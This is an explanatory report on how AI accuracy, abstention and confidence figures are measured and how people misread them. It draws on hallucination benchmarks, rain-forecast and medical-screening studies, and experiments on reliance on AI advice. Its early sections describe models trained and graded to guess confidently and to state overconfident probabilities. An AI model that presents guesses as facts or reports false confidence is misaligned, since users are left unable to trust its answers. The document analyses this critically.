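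### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can help its users by abstaining only if its developers have a reason to let it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks give them a reason not to. A typical benchmark awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is above 0 unless the guess is certain to be wrong. A developer who wants a high score should therefore want a model that always guesses.

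A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns 0, the expected score of an answer is p − (1 − p)L. This is above 0 when p > L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark sets L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule in another form. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L points less, and putting those two losses into the rule's formula gives the same threshold. The table applies these penalties to the system with 900 right answers.

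| Penalty per error | Confidence needed | Score if it answers all 1,000 | Score if it answers the top 900 | Score if it answers the top 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | **900** | 855 | 594 |
| 1 | 50% | 800 | **810** | 588 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | **720** | 576 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 450 | **540** |

Under ordinary grading, abstaining on the last 100 questions lowers the score from 900 to 855, even though the model gets most of them wrong. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, a system that answers everything does no better than one that never answers.

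Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an honest abstention could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They propose adding penalties for errors to existing benchmarks and stating them in the instructions, as some human exams do, so that a model can guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large.

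The incentive explains only some of the errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model learning to imitate text will make up answers about facts that appear too rarely in the text to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Grading helps explain why later training doesn't teach models to admit such gaps. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a different reward would help. In its experiments, giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

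### How well language models abstain

A model can have higher accuracy than another and still give far more wrong answers. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Although o4-mini had higher accuracy, GPT-5-mini was right about 43% of the time when it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Neither is a good source of obscure facts, but a user of GPT-5-mini would see far fewer false ones.

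The same paper reports a February 2026 test of a simple way of abstaining on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check cut the wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, but it also cut the right answers from 71% to 61%. On the risk–coverage curve, coverage fell from about 99% to 70%, and selective risk from about 28% to 13%. The other three models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also made fewer errors but lost accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked all four lower for using the check.

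When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Some newer benchmarks score abstention directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 6,000-question test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and runs from −100 to 100. At the benchmark's release in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5 got about 49% of the questions wrong and Grok 4 about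 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had lower accuracy, 36%, but the best score, 4.8, because it got only about 31% wrong.

Scores rose quickly over the following year. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67%, which implies it got about 24% of the questions wrong and left only about 9% unanswered or partly answered, compared with about 33% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The newer model therefore scored higher because it answered more questions correctly, and it was less likely to hold back on those it couldn't answer correctly.

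A result from November 2026 suggests that models can do much better at declining to answer when they are unsure. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on an updated version of the test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

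This measure is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The name is easy to misread, because a rate of 4.2% doesn't mean that 4.2% of the model's answers are false. If the updated test keeps the same definition, a model with 45% accuracy and a 4.2% rate gets about 2.3% of all the questions wrong, which is close to 5% of the answers it gives.

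The website Live in the Future made this kind of mistake with GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, or 0.65 for every correct one.

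A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The main score has a related weakness: a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the original 36 models. A deployer needs to see coverage alongside either figure.

### Objections to relying on a model's own confidence

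Training can distort the confidence that a language model expresses. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after it had learned from text. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards answers people or programs rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that one cause is that training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025, according to Kalai and colleagues. All reported accuracies were below 30%, so these models were nearly certain of answers that were usually wrong.

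Those figures are old, and a deployer can correct overconfidence as long as the confidence ranking is sound. Errors that look exactly like right answers are harder to correct. The consistency check can't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer both times, and model A from the earlier sections always fails this way.

A change in the questions can be more harmful. If users ask more questions on which the model has low confidence, the system answers a smaller share of them at the same error rate. But suppose a new law makes the model's knowledge out of date, and it answers 100 questions about that law wrongly with high confidence. Added to the 600 answers already above the threshold, 6 of which were wrong, these raise the selective risk from 1% to about 15%, and the confidence scores do not reflect the increase.

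Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so the proposed grading, which spells out the penalty for a wrong answer, makes a test less like ordinary use. A model might abstain appropriately when the instructions mention a 75% threshold but go back to guessing when a clerk types a plain question. Showing users the model's confidence and letting them decide isn't always safer, because some people disregard low-confidence warnings.

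A deployer can deal with much of this by testing the score on its own questions, worded as its staff would word them, and using the results to set the threshold. It then has to keep checking a random sample of the answers that pass, because staff who review only the cases the system refers to them will never see the wrong answers that score above the threshold.

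## Experiments on how people read percentages and frequencies

Psychologists have been testing how people read percentages and frequencies for decades, mostly with weather forecasts and medical tests. They have found two problems that also arise with AI accuracy figures. People often see a percentage without being told what it is a percentage of, and people who have all the right rates often combine them wrongly.

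### What "a 30% chance of rain" means to people

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Respondents could choose between rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

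About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct answer, rain on 30% of days, but between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans most often chose rain for 30% of the time. When asked which of the three answers made least sense, they most often picked the correct one, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, some in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

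People who misread a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region, believe that it will definitely rain and wonder only when or where.

An earlier study, by Allan Murphy and colleagues in 1980, found a different confusion among 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students. Only 3% thought the percentage was a share of the time and 3% a share of the area, but 56% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it gives the chance at any one point. Murphy's team concluded that people understood the probability but not the event it referred to. Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that the probability wasn't the difficulty, since most of their respondents could correctly restate 30% as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against. They attribute the confusion to the missing reference class, because the forecast doesn't specify what the 30% is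 a share of. They suggest adding that it rains on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, but they didn't test that wording.

People seem to learn little from experience with probability forecasts of rain. Dutch forecasters had used probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam misread them. Across the five cities, people who had been exposed to these forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the answer that the percentage refers to a share of days. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that many people still thought the percentage meant how much of the area would get rain or how much of the time it would rain.

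Doctors and patients can also understand the same percentage differently. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

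"This system is 90% accurate" also doesn't specify what the 90% is a percentage of. It could be the questions in a test, the answers that a company's staff will receive, repeated attempts at one question, or the statements within each answer. The last reading is like taking a 30% chance of rain to mean rain in 30% of the region. A manager who believes that every report is 90% correct will look for a small error in each one, when the system may produce nine correct reports for every one that is entirely wrong.

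Misreading a number doesn't always lead to a different decision. Participants in the rain study also said how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who thought the forecast percentage referred to days, 54% among those who thought it referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region. But carrying an umbrella takes little effort, so the question was a weak test of how misreadings affect decisions.

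### The screening problem, in percentages and in counts

Naming the group is not enough when the reader has to combine several rates, as with the essay detector in the first section. Psychologists have studied how people do this mainly with a problem about breast cancer screening. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people the same information in two forms.

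| | In percentages | In natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened who have breast cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 |
| Women with cancer who test positive | 80% | 8 of every 10 |
| Women without cancer who test positive | 9.6% | 95 of every 990 |

A woman has just tested positive. How likely is it that she has cancer? A reader who has the percentages needs five steps:

1. Multiply 1% by 80% to get the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, which is 0.8%.
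2. Subtract 1% from 100% to get the share without cancer, 99%.
3. Multiply 99% by 9.6% to get the share who are healthy but test positive, about 9.5%.
4. Add 0.8% and 9.5% to get the share who test positive, 10.3%.
5. Divide 0.8% by 10.3%. The answer is about 7.8%.

A reader who has the counts needs only the last two. Of the 8 + 95 = 103 women with positive results, 8 have cancer, which is again about 7.8%.

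*Natural frequencies* are counts that all come from one starting group, here 1,000 women, which the writer splits into smaller and smaller groups. The 8 and the 95 can be added because they already reflect how rare cancer is, but the 80% and the 9.6% can't be, because the first is a share of 10 women and the second a share of 990. The first three steps bring the sizes of those groups back into the calculation.

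Readers can also use the counts to find how likely a woman with a negative result is to have cancer. The table in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* shows 897 women with negative results, 2 of whom have cancer.

Rewording percentages as figures like "10 in 1,000" doesn't make them natural frequencies. A leaflet could say that 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, that 800 in 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 women without cancer also test positive. Each figure refers to a separate group of 1,000, so the reader still has to do all five steps. A reader who took the shortcut of dividing 800 by 896 would wrongly conclude that a woman with a positive result has an 89% chance of having cancer.

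"Correct 9 out of 10 times" is a plain frequency of this kind and contains the same information as "90% accurate". Replacing "times" with something definite, such as "test questions", can show readers what the 90% refers to. But the phrase doesn't break the results down by type of case, so readers can't use it to work out how reliable a flag or an answer to a hard question is. The first section described the essay detector in natural frequencies, because it split one group of 1,000 students into cheats and honest students and counted the flagged ones in each.

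### How many people find the right answer

The screening problem goes back to David Eddy, who wrote in 1982 about asking physicians to solve it. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* calls Eddy's study informal and notes that the group of physicians was unspecified. It also describes a better documented study from 1978, in which Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave a similar problem to 60 medical students and physicians. Eleven gave the right answer, which was about 2%, and 27 gave the most common answer, 95%.

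Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solved 16% of such problems when they saw percentages and 46% when they saw natural frequencies. In their 1998 study, doctors solved 8% with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

Those results were better than average. In a 2017 meta-analysis, which is also a chapter of Jacobs's *On the Significance of Information* (2021), Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 papers with 9,611 participants. For the simplest kind of experiment, they estimate that 4% of people find the right answer from percentages (margin of error 1% to 14%) and 24% from natural frequencies (13% to 40%).

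Success rates in individual studies of natural frequencies ranged from almost zero to 90%. Experimental design explains part of this range. Adding a diagram raised success by 23 percentage points with natural frequencies and by 22 points with percentages, so people who saw percentages and a diagram did about as well as people who saw natural frequencies alone. Paying participants for right answers also seemed to help, which suggests that some failures came from lack of effort. But McDowell and Jacobs found large differences between studies that none of the features they recorded could explain.

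Natural frequencies may help people more if they are comfortable with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies helped mainly students who scored high on a numeracy test. The meta-analysis suggests that both groups gain, from 4% to 26% among low scorers and from 15% to 51% among high scorers. However, few studies measured numeracy, and the estimate for low scorers is too uncertain to establish whether they gain less.

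Some researchers doubt that natural frequencies help the public understand medical test results. In 2009 Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger reported that about half of a sample from the general public, including older people, answered accurately when they saw natural frequencies. The right answers were close to 1%, but the researchers counted anything below 5% as accurate. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues repeated the study online with 160 Americans in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (2016). Under the same generous scoring, about 60% of people succeeded with natural frequencies and about 15% with percentages. When only the exact answer counted, the figures fell to 2% and zero.

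One of the problems, about a test for Down syndrome, shows why the scoring mattered so much. Of 10,000 people tested, 15 had the condition. The test was positive for 12 of them and for 799 of the others, so the right answer was 12 out of 811. But 28% of the people who saw these counts repeated the base rate, "15 out of 10,000". That answer counted as correct under the generous scoring because it is below 5%.

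Pighin and colleagues then gave 104 other people a problem in which repeating the base rate would lead them to dismiss a likely diagnosis. The test was now positive for all 15 affected cases and only 10 of the others, so a positive result meant a 60% chance of Down syndrome. Only 20% of the people who saw counts put the chance above half, compared with 71% of those who saw percentages. Nearly half of those who saw counts again repeated the base rate.

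This result shows that natural frequencies can mislead, but it is weak evidence that percentages are better. Of the people who saw percentages, 6% got the exact answer, compared with 16% of those who saw counts, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the 71% were on the right side of one half by luck. The most common mistake in that group was to subtract the false-positive rate from the detection rate, which gives almost 100%. McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018) defended natural frequencies in a reply titled *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*.

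### Why the counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their result partly by evolution. People and animals have always learned about risks by encountering cases one at a time, so human minds should be better prepared for counts of cases than for percentages, which are a recent invention. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people have a specialised mental mechanism for frequencies.

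Steven Sloman and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2003, which Aron Barbey and Sloman developed in a 2007 review. On their *nested-sets* account, counts help because they make it easy to see which group is part of which. The 8 women are part of the 10, and the 10 are part of the 1,000. Anything else that shows this structure, such as a diagram or clearer wording, should also help, with no need for a special mechanism.

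Experiments with diagrams are good evidence for this view. In experiments that Kimihiko Yamagishi published in 2003, between 70% and 81% of people solved a problem about sorting gemstones, stated in probabilities, when it included a picture like a roulette wheel. The problem used easy fractions such as a half and a third, which probably also helped.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that nesting was always part of their idea. Natural frequencies are nested counts by definition, and the two researchers' original equations divide a part by the whole that contains it. They never claimed that every kind of frequency would help, so the nested-sets criticism applies much more to Cosmides and Tooby, who expected frequencies in general to help.

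One way to separate the explanations is to keep the nesting but replace the people with chances. A problem can say that a woman has 1,000 chances, that 10 of them are chances of having cancer, and that 8 of those 10 are chances of also testing positive. The arithmetic is the same as with 1,000 women. From only seven such comparisons, McDowell and Jacobs estimate that 40% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 19% with chances. This suggests that counting real cases helps in addition to the nesting, but the estimates have very wide margins of error.

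Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, found that differences in how people think predict how well they do on these problems. Such differences should matter less if an evolved mechanism solved the problems automatically. Critics of this approach reply that clever or motivated people do better at most problems, so their success here is weak evidence about the mechanism.

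McDowell and Jacobs conclude that, apart from the claims about evolution, the two sides largely agree that natural frequencies make the structure of a problem visible and shorten the calculation. McDowell worked at the same institute as Gigerenzer, so some nested-sets theorists might describe the dispute differently. The dispute matters little to someone who has to present test results, because both accounts support using nested counts and neither gives a reason to expect that rewriting 90% as "9 out of 10" will help much.

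### People who turn counts back into percentages

Three-quarters of people still fail Bayesian problems stated in natural frequencies, even though these require only an addition and a division. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, and was asked to write down their working.

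In one problem, students had to find the proportion of people with fresh needle marks who are addicted to heroin. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted and all 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990, so the answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Students converted counts into percentages before calculating in 49% of the problems given as counts, but converted percentages into counts in only 18% of the problems given as percentages.

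| Form of the problem | What the student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

The method the students used made far more difference than the form of the problem. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school mathematics had taught the students to treat probabilities as the proper way to solve such problems. They compare this to a 1942 experiment in which people learned a complicated way to measure water with three jars and kept using it when a much simpler way would have worked.

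The students chose their own method, so those who used counts may have understood the problem better. One comparison in the study suggests otherwise. The 42 students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of their problems and the others solved 21%, but both groups used counts about equally often.

### From patients and students to deployers

Nearly all of these experiments tested students, patients, doctors or members of the public. The meta-analysis also includes some management executives, who are probably the participants most similar to people who deploy AI systems. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) mentions benefits in medicine, law and education. None of the experiments asked anyone to decide whether to buy an AI system or how much to trust it.

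A deployer has more time and more at stake than a stranger stopped in the street, but the extra time alone may not help much. The Regensburg students had a calculator and no time limit, and spent about 25 minutes on their two problems, but most of their answers were still wrong.

The experiments also made the task easier than it is at work, because participants received every number they needed and could take each one as true. A deployer who has only an accuracy figure lacks some of those numbers and cannot get them by changing the figure's format.

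Even a perfect breakdown describes a group. Pighin and colleagues quote a scene from Max Frisch's novel *Homo Faber* where a man tells a mother that only three to ten percent of snake bites are fatal. She answers that this would be a comfort if she had a hundred daughters, but she has one child. Pighin and colleagues argue that patients, too, want to know about their own case. Someone who has a single answer from an AI system is in a similar position.

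The findings about screening should carry over best to systems that flag cases. A hospital manager who reads about an AI tool for X-rays faces the same arithmetic as the doctors did with mammograms, and will probably make some of the same mistakes. The findings are a much weaker basis for predicting what the manager would do after reading that a chatbot is "correct 9 out of 10 times", because that decision involves trust in a machine as well as arithmetic.

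## Experiments on people who are told an AI's accuracy

In some experiments, people make decisions with advice from an AI system. Researchers tell some of them how often the system is right, then count how often people follow its advice. The researchers rarely ask what people think the accuracy figure means, so they usually have to infer a misreading from behaviour, for example when someone follows bad advice because the system is right on average.

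### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online crowd workers to decide whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fake ones. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

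| What the workers saw | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The review and the classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the classifier | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the workers had no real ability to spot fakes on their own. If they had always accepted the classifier's label, they would have scored 87%. Their actual scores imply that they accepted roughly two-thirds of the labels when they saw no accuracy figure and about four-fifths when they saw one.

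Lai and Tan then falsely told other workers that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its labels hadn't changed. Workers accepted the labels a little less often as the stated accuracy fell. But even those who read "50%" accepted more labels than workers who saw no figure, and they judged significantly more reviews correctly. With only two possible answers, a classifier that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the 50% figure should have made workers less willing to accept its labels.

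One possible explanation is that any number makes a system look tested. Lai and Tan's finding that a heatmap highlighting random words also made workers accept more labels fits this explanation.

The effect of the 50% figure disappeared when the statement continued "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". Workers who saw this wording accepted about 10% fewer labels than those who saw only the percentage, bringing acceptance close to the rate with no figure. The extra words add no information, and the research in the previous section gives little reason to expect them to help. Perhaps "5 out of 10" reminds people of a coin toss and "50%" doesn't. Lai and Tan tried the wording only with the false figures of 50% and 60%, so their experiment doesn't show how adding "about 9 out of 10" would affect the way people interpret a true figure of 87%.

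It is also unclear how reliably an accuracy figure raises trust. A later experiment on the same task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement. In 2024 Daehwan Ahn and colleagues found a significant increase, but it had only a modest effect on people's performance.

It was reasonable for workers to accept more labels after reading "87%", because the reviews they judged came from the same test set on which the researchers had measured that accuracy. The figure was therefore a good estimate of the chance that a label was correct when workers knew nothing else about the review. The reaction to "50%" is better evidence of a misunderstanding, because people responded more to the presence of a figure than to its size.

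### An overall figure or a figure for each case

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared an overall accuracy figure with information about the particular case. They recruited 272 Americans online to guess from census records whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone. The others saw the predictions of a model with 80% accuracy, in one of four forms:

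- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after an introduction explaining that the model was correct 80% of the time
- the prediction with the model's confidence in it
- the prediction with the model's accuracy for similar individuals, next to the overall 80%

Behzad and colleagues calculated the accuracy for similar individuals by training a decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of simple questions. The tree automatically sorted people into narrower reference classes, groups for whom the model tended to be right or wrong. If the model had been right about 82.5% of the people in a group, participants saw "82.5%" for anyone in that group.

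Participants made ten practice guesses and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. The model was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. For four of those eight, the researchers deliberately chose cases where the model's confidence and local accuracy were both above 80%, which was misleading. For the other four, both were below 80%, which was a fair warning.

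The control group scored 78.0%, which left little room for the model to help. People who saw only the prediction scored 79.0%, and those who also knew the model's overall accuracy scored 79.6%, neither significantly better than working alone. Scores were significantly better among people shown the model's confidence (82.5%) or its accuracy for similar individuals (81.5%). However, the difference between the groups shown overall accuracy and confidence was only about one question in 40, and with some 50 people in each group it could be due to chance.

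The differences were clearer in how often people followed the model. The table shows how much each kind of information multiplied the odds that people followed it, compared with showing the prediction alone. If someone follows four predictions in five, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.3 raises the share to about 84%, and doubling them raises it to about 89%.

| Information added | Model right | Model wrong, signal gave a warning | Model wrong, signal misleading |
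|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.32 | 1.38 (could be chance) | 1.31 (could be chance) |
| Confidence in each prediction | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The overall figure raised the odds by about a third whether the model was right or wrong, as expected, since the figure is the same for every case.

Confidence and local accuracy helped people choose which predictions to reject. People followed fewer wrong predictions when these signals gave a warning and more when the signals were misleading. The two effects roughly cancelled out across the eight wrong predictions, so scores improved mainly because people followed the model more often when it was right. Confidence seemed to mislead people more than local accuracy did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

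The result depends heavily on how often the signals mislead. Behzad and colleagues made them misleading for half of the wrong predictions. In the imaginary system from the section on selective prediction, only 6 of the 100 wrong answers had a confidence above the overall accuracy of 90%. Local figures should help people more with a system like that, and less with one that is usually confident when it is wrong.

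### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments to test whether a model's stated accuracy still affects people's trust once they have seen some of its mistakes. They measured trust by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and by asking them directly. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. According to the summary in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people reported more trust in a model with a high stated accuracy, but the effect shrank once they saw it do worse in practice.

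This is reassuring only where people find out whether the answers were right. A hospital may learn within days that a tool missed a fracture, but a company that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts may not discover an error for years, if at all. Until then, its staff have little besides the stated figure and their own expectations to judge the chatbot's accuracy by.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) found that those expectations can be too high for advice from the language model GPT-4. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts, or 56%, against 33% for random guessing. The researchers then grouped transcripts into sets of five in which GPT-4 had been right once, twice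 or three times, to create advisers with 20%, 40% and 60% accuracy. Participants made their own guesses, saw the adviser's guesses and could then change their own.

People who didn't know the accuracy of the 20% adviser relied on it so much that they did worse than they had on their own. Telling people the figure prevented this drop. The 60% adviser improved people's results by a similar amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do, and concluded that people relied on the poor adviser because they expected it to be much better than it was.

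The experiment is a good argument for stating a system's accuracy, since people who don't see a figure will assume one. It also seems to conflict with Lai and Tan's result, where a low figure increased trust. One of several differences between the studies is that 20% is worse than guessing among three contestants, while 50% is equal to guessing between two kinds of review. Participants may also have expected more from GPT-4 than the earlier crowd workers did from an unnamed machine, so a low figure would have lowered their expectations more.

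Bhattacharya and colleagues' accuracy figures, such as "20%", described exactly the five answers that each participant would see. Deployers rarely have the advantage of a figure measured on the same answers that people will use.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried using analogies to explain an AI system's stated accuracy. Familiar analogies helped people understand the figure, but this didn't necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions.

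### Confidence scores in practice

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied how people respond to a model's stated accuracy and to the confidence it attaches to each prediction. In the statistical tests published with the paper, confidence had a much larger effect than stated accuracy on how strongly people believed a prediction, but it had no significant effect on whether they agreed with the model or how much they said they trusted it. Stated accuracy had a small effect on all three. People therefore used the confidence score to judge the prediction, as they should, but many didn't act on it.

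The format of the confidence score may be part of the problem. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 volunteers without medical training judged whether 15 photographs of moles showed cancer. They gave an answer, saw the suggestion of an AI model that was correct on 12 of the 15, and could then change their answer. Some saw no confidence score, others saw an uncalibrated or calibrated percentage, and the rest saw the calibrated score as counts. For one mole, this last group read that the model would call 72 of 100 similar moles benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

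Only the people who saw counts switched more often when the model was more confident. They were also the only group to become less confident when the model agreed with them and both were wrong. Their confidence fell by about 3 points out of 100, while that of people who saw no score rose by about 13. Yet the people who saw counts did not report finding the score any easier to understand.

People shown counts still made the most harmful mistake, which was abandoning a right answer for the model's wrong one. This happened in 12 of 21 chances with counts, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages, 12 of 24 with uncalibrated percentages and 8 of 18 with no score. These numbers are too small to rank the formats, but there is no sign in them that any format helped.

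In Cao and colleagues' combined figures, participants who disagreed with the model switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They disagreed with it 375 times. The model was wrong in 86 of those cases, and participants switched in 46 of them (53%). It was right in the other 289, and they switched in 154 (53%).

People also rarely notice when a confidence score is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the cities in photographs with the help of an AI system. The system was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. They took its advice more often than people with the well-calibrated system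 did, including when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points with the system's help, compared with 12 points for the well-calibrated group. People with the underconfident system rejected more correct advice and gained 6.5 points.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated system now recognised the problem. But they lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Their final results were not significantly better. A deployer would do better to correct the confidence scores before staff see them than to warn staff that the scores are wrong.

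### Students working with language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. The screen gave the system's historical accuracy as about 76%.

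No system in the experiment had the stated accuracy of 76%. Half of the session used a specialised network that scored 87.9% on a standard test, and the other half used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%). The 76% was a rough summary of the two, so it understated the network's accuracy and overstated Claude's. The researchers wanted only to convey that the system was capable but fallible. A company that publishes one accuracy figure for a product that uses several models would likewise give customers a number that might not match the model answering them.

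The figure was even less suitable when a student's first answer differed from the system's, which is when the student needed it. The published results cover 206 such cases and imply that the system was right in only about 52% of them. The researchers had chosen fairly hard puzzles, and a system tends to be less reliable than usual when someone has a reason to disagree with it.

The students' accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% when they saw the system's answer. The explanation that followed made them more confident but didn't improve their accuracy further. Students who were least confident in their first answer adopted the system's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most confident.

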